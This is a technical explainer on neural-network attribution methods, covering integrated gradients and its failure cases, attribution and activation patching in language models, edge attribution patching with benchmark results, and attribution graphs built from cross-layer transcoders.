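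With several inputs, the missing credit can distort the explanation. Suppose F = step(x1 − 0.5) + 0.2 · x2, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1.2, and x1 causes 1 of that, but the attributions are 0 for x1 and 0.2 for x2. The completeness check finds a gap of 1 but doesn't identify the input responsible. Gaps can also cancel. For step(x1 − 0.5) − step(x2 − 0.5), the output is 0 at both ends of the path and both attributions are 0, so the check passes even though x1 raises the output by 1 and x2 lowers it by 1.

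A steep but continuous rise can produce a similar gap. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.5))) rises almost entirely within a hundredth of the path, and its exact attribution is 1. A sum over 100 points gives 2.5 because one point lands on the steepest part, while a sum over 101 points gives 0.14. With 1,000 points the sum is 1.00, whereas the sum for the step stays at 0 however many points are used.

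The step function is differentiable everywhere except at one point but violates completeness, so differentiability almost everywhere does not guarantee completeness. The 2016 paper's footnote required only that the discontinuities of the derivatives have measure zero. The step function meets that requirement, so the completeness result was false as stated. The 2017 footnote adds a continuity requirement, which excludes the step function.

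Even continuity and differentiability almost everywhere aren't quite enough. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021), Lerma and Lucas point to Cantor's staircase, a function that rises continuously from 0 to 1. It is flat at 1/2 over the middle third of the interval, flat at 1/4 and 3/4 over the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on without end. The flat stretches have a total length of 1, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and integrates to 0, even though the function rises by 1.

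Completeness requires the output to be absolutely continuous along the path, meaning that its total change over a set of short stretches must shrink to zero as their combined length does. A step function fails this condition because it changes by 1 over any stretch that contains the step, however short. The staircase also fails, because its whole rise occurs over stretches of arbitrarily small combined length. A ReLU network is absolutely continuous because its slopes are bounded over any limited range of inputs.

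The partial derivatives must also exist at almost every point of the path, which is a stronger condition than existing at almost every possible input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The function has a kink wherever x1 = x2. This line has zero area, but the whole path lies on it, so integrated gradients is undefined.

Software still returns an answer, but it depends on how the network is implemented. ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 and ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 both compute the maximum of x1 and x2, but with a slope of 0 at the kink, the first gives all the credit to x2 and the second gives it all to x1. Both pass the completeness check. The argument from implementation invariance therefore applies only where the derivatives exist along almost all of the path.

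Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn made the theory for ordinary networks more rigorous. They consider networks whose layers are analytic functions or ReLUs, which also covers max operations because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. Between the baseline and the input, such a network is analytic except on a boundary of measure zero. If the part of the path that lies on that boundary has zero length, the kinks do not affect the integral.

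The 2023 paper confirms this by replacing each ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, a smooth function that approaches ReLU as β grows. Under the same condition on the path, the smooth network's attributions approach those of the ReLU network. Kinks can still make attributions sensitive to small changes in the input. For max(x1, x2) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x1 at (1.01, 1) and to x2 at (1, 1.01).

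As a sigmoid becomes steeper and approaches a step function, its integrated gradients attribution stays close to 1, but the step function's own attribution is 0.

### Adding a term for each jump

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) uses this limit to extend the method to functions with jumps. The paper came from ZestFinance, a company concerned with loan decisions. Lenders must explain their models' outputs, and many of those models contain decision trees, whose outputs are constant between thresholds. Gradient boosting, a common way to build these trees, uses derivatives of the loss during training, but the finished trees have a slope of zero almost everywhere.

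The method divides the path at each jump, applies ordinary integrated gradients to the continuous stretches and adds a separate term for each jump. If the jump occurs at a threshold on one input, the whole jump is attributed to that input. For step(x1 − 0.5) + 0.2 · x2, the attributions become 1 for x1 and 0.2 for x2, which add up to the change in output.

A path can also cross several thresholds at the same point. Suppose the output is 1 only if x1 and x2 are both above 0.5, and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If x1 crosses its threshold first, the output changes only when x2 crosses, and vice versa. The method averages over the possible orders, as the Shapley value does in game theory, and gives each input an attribution of 1/2.

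This average requires the output in every region that meets at the crossing, so a crossing that involves k thresholds requires 2^k evaluations. Merrill and his co-authors report that this is rarely a burden, since at most a few crossings in a thousand in their studies involved more than one threshold.

Having to know where the jumps are is a greater restriction. A program can read a decision tree's thresholds from the tree, and each threshold applies to one input. A step unit in a neural network usually combines several inputs, as in step(x1 + x2 − 1), so its boundary is slanted. Merrill and colleagues suggest dividing such a jump among the inputs according to the direction perpendicular to the boundary, but their proof does not cover slanted boundaries. An analyst could find the jumps by running the network at many points along the path, but would still need a rule for dividing them.

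Completeness alone does not determine the division, because smoothing a jump in different ways can lead to different attributions in the limit. Merrill and colleagues prove that their division is the only one that satisfies their full list of axioms. One axiom requires that exchanging the baseline and the input reverses the sign of every attribution, and another requires that attributions depend only on the function's behaviour near the path.

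In one experiment, they trained boosted trees on a two-dimensional classification problem with a third, artificial input. The method gave this input no credit when it was pure noise, some when it was a mixture of noise and the correct answer, and all the credit when it was the correct answer. They also applied the method to combinations of trees and neural networks, but the discontinuities in those models came from the trees, whose thresholds were known.

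## What attribution patching requires of a network

Integrated gradients assigns credit to the input. To find which parts of the network produced the output, researchers often use activation patching instead. They replace one internal activation with its value on another input, let the rest of the network run, and measure how much the output changes. This method uses no derivatives. Attribution patching uses a derivative to estimate the same change. The estimate is much faster to compute but can be badly wrong.

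### Activation patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains the method with two prompts for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Before it chooses a word, the model computes a score, or logit, for every word in its vocabulary. The metric here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The procedure is as follows:

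1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value. All later operations use the new value.
4. Subtract the metric in step 2 from the metric in step 3.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each activation of interest.

GPT-2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. At each word position it keeps a running total, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Nanda patched the residual stream at each layer and position. In the early layers, only a patch at the giver's name in the second half of the sentence restored the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last word of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. The middle layers therefore move the information about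 who gives the bag from the name to the last word.

Nanda pastes clean values into the corrupted run to test whether an activation is enough to restore the answer. An experimenter can also paste corrupted values into the clean run to test whether the clean answer depends on that activation.

Activation patching requires only that the experimenter can read an activation, replace it and rerun the network. It doesn't use derivatives, so it also works on networks that have no useful ones. The metric can be discontinuous, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the network makes random choices, the experimenter can use the same random numbers in each run or average over several runs.

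The drawback is that each patch requires its own forward pass. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, has 1,200 attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. Patching every head at every position of a 100-word prompt takes 120,000 runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme case in *AtP*. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion separate neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments).

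### A first-order estimate

Let m(h) be the metric as a function of one activation h, with the prompt and the weights fixed. If h₀ is the current value and h₁ the replacement, activation patching measures m(h₁) − m(h₀). Where m is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

m(h₁) − m(h₀) = (h₁ − h₀) · m′(h₀) + ½ (h₁ − h₀)² · m″(c)

for some c between h₀ and h₁. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the second:

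estimated effect = (replacement value − current value) × derivative of the metric at the current value

If the activation is a vector, the analyst multiplies each element's change by its derivative and adds the products.

One backward pass from the metric gives the derivatives for all activations. The analysis also needs two forward passes, to obtain the current and replacement values. Nanda counts a backward pass as equivalent to two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to four. For the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL, patching each one would take 30,000 times as much compute.

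These are inference-time derivatives, and Nanda stresses that they are not the usual gradients with respect to parameters.

Only the operations between the patched activation and the metric need to be differentiable. Suppose a network computes h = 3 · step(x) and then m = 2h. The derivative of m with respect to x is zero wherever it exists, so a saliency map would be blank. But the derivative with respect to h is 2, so attribution patching estimates that changing h from 0 to 3 raises m by 6, which is the actual change. Attribution patching can therefore work in a network's later layers even if its early layers contain step functions.

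The metric must also have a useful derivative. A difference between logits does, but a metric that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is flat almost everywhere, so every estimate would be zero.

### How the estimate goes wrong

Take m(h) = ReLU(h − 1). The metric is 0 until h reaches 1 and then rises with a slope of 1.

| Change in h | True effect | Derivative at the current value | Estimate |
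|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| From 3 to 0 | −2 | 1 | −3 |

In the first row, the estimate misses the whole effect because the slope at h = 0 does not reflect the rise that starts at h = 1. In the second row, the estimate extends the slope of 1 down to h = 0, although the metric stops falling at h = 1.

The result therefore depends on which run supplies the derivative. Nanda takes the derivative on the corrupted run, while Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean one. If h were 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, Nanda's version would give 0 and Kramár's would give −3.

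Averaging the derivative along the path, as integrated gradients does, corrects the estimates in both rows. Between 0 and 3 the slope is 0 for one third of the distance and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying this by the changes of 3 and −3 gives 2 and −2. Averaging over only a few points gives an approximation. Five evenly spaced points, ending at the replacement value, give 2.4 and −1.8.

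A smooth curve also causes errors. If the metric is m(h) = h², moving h from 1 to 3 raises it by 8, but the derivative at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 4. The missing 4 is the second-order Taylor term, which grows with the square of the change in h. This helps explain Nanda's finding that attribution patching works reasonably well for small pieces of the network, such as the output of one attention head, and poorly for the residual stream, which contains the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

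### Two kinds of missed component

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the first systematic study of these errors, on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They focused on false negatives, which are components with a large effect but a small estimated effect. False positives matter less because an analyst can actually patch the highest-ranked components and discard those with no effect. They found two common causes of false negatives.

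Saturation can make attribution patching underestimate the effect of a change. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to, and gives those positions weights that add up to 1. When only one key changes, the weight on its position follows a sigmoid curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. For example, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is 0.99995 at s = 10, with a slope of about 0.00005. Changing s to −10 lowers the weight by almost 1, but multiplying the slope by the change in s gives an estimated fall of about 0.001.

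To correct this, Kramár and his co-authors recompute the attention weight with the new key or query. They then multiply the actual change in the weight by the derivative of the metric with respect to that weight, so the linear estimate starts after the saturated operation. Doing this for every key and query takes less compute than two forward passes. In one test on the 12-billion-parameter model, where the clean prompt asked for Barcelona's country and the other prompt asked for Beijing's, this correction accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives among the attention components.

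The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose its direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If attribution patching estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it returns 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true total.

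GradDrop, the correction for cancellation, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the derivative through that layer's contribution to zero. This removes any indirect effect that passes through the layer. GradDrop then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the example, suppose the network has five layers and the whole indirect effect goes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives 10, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other three gives 0.1. The result is 10.3/4, or about 2.6, which is an inaccurate estimate of 1 but large enough for an analyst to notice the component.

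Limited evidence suggests that cancellation caused the errors. Kramár and colleagues highlighted three neurons that GradDrop had moved far up the ranking. Their ratios of direct to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios are consistent with cancellation, since indirect effects must have offset most of the direct ones. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

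Together, the two corrections make up the method AtP\*. Even without them, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than every alternative in the study, including patching in random order and patching components in groups. AtP\* did better still on single pairs of prompts, but GradDrop helped less over many pairs because cancellation tended to depend on the particular prompt. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. The study compared how the methods ranked components, but did not test how close the estimated effects were to the true ones.

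Kramár and colleagues also offer a check for remaining false negatives. An analyst sets aside the highest-ranked components, patches random subsets of the rest and computes a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking missed. The check uses only forward runs, so it doesn't rely on the derivatives being tested.

### Connections between components

Attribution patching can also estimate the importance of a connection, or edge, between two components. In a transformer, each component reads the sum of what earlier components have written. To patch the edge from u to v, an experimenter gives v the replacement value of u's output while all other components still receive the current value. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect as

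(replacement output of u − current output of u) × derivative of the metric with respect to v's input

A network with 100 components in sequence has up to 4,950 edges. Exact patching needs a separate run for each edge, but edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the scores for all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers use the highest-scoring edges to build a circuit, a small part of the network that performs a particular task.

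EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging derivatives over several points, which usually takes more passes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. EAP-IG-inputs moves the network's input gradually from one prompt's word vectors to the other's and averages the derivatives at each activation along the way. EAP-IG-activations moves the internal activations instead. With Z points and L layers, the number of passes is proportional to Z for the first version and to Z × L for the second. For five points and 32 layers, that is roughly 5 passes compared with 160.

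The two versions can give different estimates even on a tiny network. Suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1, the activation is h = x² and the metric is m = h². Patching h from 0 to 1 raises the metric by 1. EAP-IG-activations moves h in a straight line, so the average derivative of m with respect to h is 1 and the estimate is correct. EAP-IG-inputs moves x in a straight line, so h is low for more of the path. The derivative is smaller at low h, so its average, and therefore the estimate, is only 2/3.

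*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this mismatch to the way EAP-IG-inputs multiplies the average derivative by the total change in h. An older method, conductance, multiplies the derivative at each step by the change in h during that step, which gives 1 in the example. The two methods give similar results if h changes at a roughly constant rate.

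The names are not used consistently. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library, CircuitKIT, and recommends EAP-IG as its default method, but the paper's formula for EAP-IG moves activations instead of inputs. Comparing published results therefore requires checking which path the method used. The library also includes EAP-GP, a variant that chooses its path step by step to avoid regions where the derivative is nearly zero.

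### Changing the derivative on purpose

Averaging along a path takes extra passes. An alternative keeps the single backward pass but changes the derivatives of some operations, so the result is no longer the network's derivative. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the rules for these changes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output score among the components of each layer in turn, from the output back to the input.

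One of these rules concerns normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before it enters a component. In a simplified form, normalisation divides the vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Replacing it with (4, −3), which also has length 5, gives (0.8, −0.6), a change of (0.2, −1.4). The derivative predicts a change of (0.8, −0.6), which is wrong in both elements. Treating the length as a constant 5 gives the correct prediction, because the difference between the two input vectors is (1, −7), and (1, −7)/5 = (0.2, −1.4). The software does this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant during the backward pass. Nanda had already recommended it for normalisation, arguing that the two activations often have similar lengths but different directions.

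Another rule covers smooth activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. RelP holds Φ(x) constant and uses it as the slope. At x = −0.75, GELU is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.001, while Φ(x) is about 0.23. Moving x to 0 raises the output by 0.17. The estimate from the derivative is 0.0006, while RelP's is 0.17. RelP is exact here because Φ(x) is the slope of the straight line from the current point to the origin, where the move ends. For a move from −0.75 to 1, the output rises by 1.01. RelP's estimate of 0.40 is too low, but it is closer than the derivative's, which is near zero.

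RelP also holds attention weights constant, and it halves the derivatives where two activations multiply each other. Without halving, the factors' attributions would add up to twice the product. For 2 × 3, the derivatives are 3 and 2, and multiplying each by its own input gives 6 and 6. Halving reduces each attribution to 3, so they add up to 6. For a ReLU, RelP uses the ordinary slope of 0 or 1, so it would make the same errors as attribution patching on ReLU(h − 1).

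Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on eight language models, using 100 prompt pairs about giving objects to people. They measured how closely the estimates from RelP and attribution patching correlated with the results of activation patching. For the outputs of the MLPs (the blocks of units that process each word position separately) in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention heads.

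To use RelP, someone has to choose a rule for each type of operation in the network, whereas automatic differentiation already has a derivative for each one. RelP therefore requires more knowledge of the architecture than attribution patching does, but neither method requires knowledge of how the network was trained.

### Benchmark scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues tests how well the circuits that each method finds reproduce the network's behaviour. The test keeps the circuit's edges as they are and replaces the activations on all other edges with values from another prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

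f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(N) is the metric for the whole network and m(∅) is the metric with every edge replaced. If these are 3 and −3, a circuit that scores 2.4 has a faithfulness of 0.9. The benchmark computes f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and averages the distance between f and 1 over the range of sizes. A score of 0 is perfect.

The following scores are for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues added the RelP figures in 2026.

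| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Simple multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

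RelP ties with plain EAP on average in Arora and colleagues' table of benchmark results, although they describe it as the best attribution method on the benchmark. They reported only the best of several RelP variants. RelP had a clearer advantage in their own experiments on individual neurons, which tested subject-verb agreement. About 200 neurons chosen with RelP reproduced the model's behaviour almost completely, and RelP beat integrated gradients in almost all settings while using one backward pass instead of ten.

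Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs performed best on average across the models in MIB. Its advantage over EAP was largest for Qwen-2.5 (half a billion parameters) on the task about names. They also had enough compute to patch every edge exactly in the smaller models.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, simple multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
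| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On Qwen-2.5, exact patching did much worse than methods that only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. They add that patching measures the effect of one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of replacing thousands together, as the test does. The benchmark therefore measures whether a method finds good circuits, and a good score doesn't prove that the method's estimates are accurate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report correlations with activation patching, which are more direct evidence of accuracy.

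A competition based on the benchmark also produced improvements that had little to do with better derivatives. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining the scores of several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components with unstable effects.

### Training is neither necessary nor sufficient

All the errors above come from the shape of the function between an activation and the metric. A curve, a flat region or two paths with opposing effects will distort the estimate however the weights were set. The ReLU(h − 1) example produces an error even though it involves no training.

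Training a network by gradient descent does not guarantee that attribution patching will give good estimates. GPT-2 Large was trained by gradient descent in the standard way, yet attribution patching's estimates were almost uncorrelated with the true effects of its MLP outputs. Gradient descent moves each weight only a short way before computing new derivatives, whereas attribution patching extends one derivative over the whole distance to the replacement value. The estimate can therefore fail even when derivatives are accurate enough nearby for training to succeed.

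Attribution patching can give accurate estimates on a network that was never trained. If someone sets a network's weights by hand so that the metric is 5h + 2, where h is the patched activation, the estimate is exact for every replacement value because the second derivative is zero. A network with curves and kinks can also give good estimates if the two prompts produce similar activations with no kink between them.

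Training may still affect how often the errors occur, since it determines how curved or saturated the network's final function is. The experiments in this section can't show whether Hebbian learning or evolution would lead to more errors or fewer, because they used only language models trained by gradient descent. An analyst can estimate how often the errors occur in a network trained another way by patching a sample of its activations and comparing the measured effects with attribution patching's estimates.

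## What attribution graphs require of a network

Attribution patching is inaccurate where the output curves or bends sharply, because it extends a single slope over a long distance. To address this problem, attribution graphs use a modified model. The analyst replaces the network's MLPs with a sparse approximation, holds the other nonlinear parts constant, and traces effects through the remaining linear connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current form of the method and applies it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. It builds on *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), which used a simpler kind of transcoder.

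### Fitting a transcoder to recorded activations

A single unit in an MLP often responds to many unrelated concepts, which makes a graph of units hard to read. A transcoder approximates the MLP using many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, and a threshold function converts the pre-activation into the feature's activation. The transcoder's output is the sum of all the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

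Dunefsky and colleagues gave each layer a separate transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer but has a different decoder vector for that layer and for each later one. The imitation of an MLP's output therefore adds up contributions from features in the same layer and in all earlier layers. The training loss is

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ · Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

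where y_ℓ is the actual MLP output at layer ℓ, ŷ_ℓ is the imitation, a_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the second term depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%.

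Gradient descent adjusts only the transcoder's own weights. The transcoder trains on vectors recorded from the network under study, which are the input to each layer and the output of its MLP. Ameisen and colleagues saved these vectors to a file system and loaded them during training. One could record the same kind of vectors from a network whose weights came from evolution.

The fitting does use one artificial derivative. The threshold function is

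JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

With θ = 1, a pre-activation of 0.9 gives 0 and a pre-activation of 1.1 gives 1.1. A slight change in θ usually leaves the output the same, so the true derivative with respect to θ is usually zero and gradient descent can't use it to adjust θ. Ameisen and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes a nonzero slope during the backward pass. A surrogate gradient serves the same purpose in a spiking network, but here the substitution affects only the interpretability tool.

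Training the transcoder takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once for each network. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre processor. With *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for cross-layer transcoders, training one for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 17 hours on eight H100s.

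### Substitution, error terms and freezing

Ameisen and colleagues then run the network with the transcoder's output in place of every MLP output, and call the result the replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's in about 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest ones.

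Agreement rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but it used its own prompts, so the figure doesn't show that transcoders have improved by that much.

One reason for disagreement is that errors accumulate. An error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder was not trained on such inputs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found this pattern in an image classifier. Performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only the late layers, and fell when they replaced every layer at every position.

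To study a particular prompt, the analyst adds an error term at each layer and position and treats it as a constant. If the MLP returned (1.0, 2.0) and the transcoder returned (0.9, 1.7), the error term is (0.1, 0.3).

The analyst then freezes two other nonlinear parts of the network, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. An attention head applies fixed matrices to the stream at each position and sums the results, weighted by its attention pattern. These weights depend nonlinearly on the stream, but if the analyst records them and holds them constant, the head's output is linear in the stream. Normalisation also becomes linear once its denominator is constant.

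The resulting local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original network on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always returned zero would also match, because the error terms would then contain each MLP's entire output.

### Computing an edge

The graph has nodes for the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the most likely outputs. An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t measures how much s contributes to the pre-activation of t. With one decoder vector per feature, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the formula is

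A(s→t) = a_s · d_sᵀ · J · e_t

where a_s is the source's activation, d_s is its decoder vector and e_t is the target's encoder vector. J is a Jacobian matrix that relates a change in the residual stream at the source to the resulting change at the target. The software computes it with stop-gradients on all MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators. For a cross-layer transcoder, the formula adds up one such term for each layer that s writes to before t reads the stream.

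Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the source feature s is one layer before the target feature t, at the same position. The source has activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 1). An attention head between the two features gives this position a weight of 0.5, and its matrices turn any vector (u, v) into (2v, 0). Normalisation then divides the stream by 2. The target's encoder vector is (3, −2). The source reaches the target by two routes, directly through the stream and through the attention head.

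| Route | Decoder vector on arrival at t | Dot product with (3, −2) | Multiplied by the activation, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly along the stream | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Through the attention head | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 4 |

The edge is therefore 4. Software gets the same number by working backwards. The backward pass turns the target's encoder vector (3, −2) into (1.5, 0.5) at the source. The dot product of that vector with the source's decoder vector (1, 1) is 2, and multiplying by the source's activation of 2 gives 4. The software can reuse (1.5, 0.5) for every other feature that writes to the stream at that point. For example, a feature with activation 1 and decoder vector (−2, 4) has an edge of −1.

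One backward pass per target computes all of that target's incoming edges, so the computation needed for the whole graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open implementation, runs these passes in batches of 256 and includes at most 7,500 features by default.

In a deeper network, a route from source to target consists of several steps. At each step, the signal either stays in the stream or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix and a fixed attention weight. J is the sum over all such routes, with the constant denominators as extra factors. The stop-gradient blocks any route through an MLP. An effect that goes through an MLP in the original network instead appears as a chain of edges through transcoder features or becomes part of an error term.

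J is therefore a sum of products of known matrices, so an analyst could compute the edge by multiplying them directly, without automatic differentiation. When s and t are at the same position and no attention head or normalisation intervenes, J is the identity matrix, and the edge is the activation times the dot product of the decoder and encoder vectors. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this dot product is the same for every prompt. The derivative through a real MLP varies between prompts because the slopes of its units change with the input.

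### Why the threshold does no harm

Since everything between features is linear, a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges, plus a constant if the encoder has a bias. Suppose a target feature has no bias and receives edges of 4 and −1, along with 1 from a token and −0.5 from an error term. Its pre-activation is 4 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5. Since this exceeds the feature's threshold of 1, its activation is also 3.5.

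JumpReLU is discontinuous at the threshold, but the edge calculation never differentiates it. Edges into a feature end at its pre-activation, before the threshold applies, and edges out of it start from its already recorded activation. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, describe a similar graph with ReLU features and note that it needs no linear approximation of any nonlinear function.

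The threshold still matters when the graph is used to predict the effect of an intervention. Removing the source in the example lowers the target's pre-activation from 3.5 to −0.5, which is below the threshold. The target's activation therefore falls to 0, a drop of 3.5, although the edge is 4. The edge correctly measures the source's contribution to the pre-activation on this prompt, but it can't be used alone to determine when the target would switch off.

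Ameisen and colleagues also avoid derivatives when they rank nodes by their effect over several steps. They take the absolute values of each node's incoming edges and divide each by their sum. The edges in the example have absolute values of 4, 1, 1 and 0.5, so the source's share is 4/6.5, or about 0.62. If the target has a share of 0.5 in an output, the source's influence on that output through this path is about 0.31. Adding up all paths gives a node's total influence, and the analyst can discard nodes whose total is small. Discarding them typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%.

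### What the network must supply

Because the edge formula contains a Jacobian, it is natural to assume that the whole network must be differentiable. In fact the graph does not need a differentiable MLP. Neither the training of the transcoder nor the calculation of edges takes a derivative through one. The network has to meet three other conditions:

- Its activations are real-valued vectors that an analyst can record and replace.
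- Its layers communicate through additive, linear routes once the analyst has frozen the attention patterns and denominators.
- A sparse transcoder can reproduce its MLP outputs closely enough for features, and not error terms, to account for most of the result.

None of the conditions mentions gradient descent, although the way a network gets its weights could affect how well a sparse transcoder fits it.

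It follows that an attribution graph should be possible for a network in which some blocks are not differentiable. This is an inference from the formulas and not an experimental result. As an illustration, suppose a block in place of an MLP returns 3 if x is above 1, and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so a saliency map would be blank and integrated gradients would attribute nothing to x. Two transcoder features can reproduce the block exactly:

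- Feature A has pre-activation x, threshold 1 and decoder weight 3.
- Feature B has pre-activation x − 1, threshold 0 and decoder weight −3.

At x = 0.5, features A and B are both inactive and the total is 0. At x = 2, feature A contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and feature B contributes 1 × (−3) = −3, for a total of 3. Here the graph has edges from x to both features and from both features to the output, so it connects x to the output even though derivatives of the original block do not. The individual edges of 6 and −3 depend on this choice of features, and only their sum corresponds to anything the block does.

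Gradient descent might not find these two features. A block with thousands of jumps in different directions might also need more features than anyone could train. The error terms would then make up most of the output, and the graph would be correct but uninformative.

Freezing could handle some other discrete parts the same way. If an attention head always attended to a single position, its pattern would consist of a 1 and many 0s, and the frozen head would still be linear. Rounding the residual stream to whole numbers after each layer would be a bigger problem. Two contributions of 0.4 would each round to 0 alone but to 1 together, so their effects would no longer add up. Some spiking and integer-only networks may fail the first two conditions for similar reasons.

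The nearest case in practice is the mixture-of-experts model. In the layers that *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes, a router scores a set of small networks, called experts, and selects only those with the highest scores. The layer combines their outputs, each with a positive weight, and adds the result to the residual stream. If a slight change in the stream moves one expert below another in the ranking, its contribution can suddenly drop to zero, which makes the layer's output jump.

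The transcoders available for *circuit-tracer* include one for GPT-OSS (20B), an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, so people have fitted transcoders to layers with jumps. However, these layers have useful slopes between the jumps, which makes them an easier test than a network of step functions would be.

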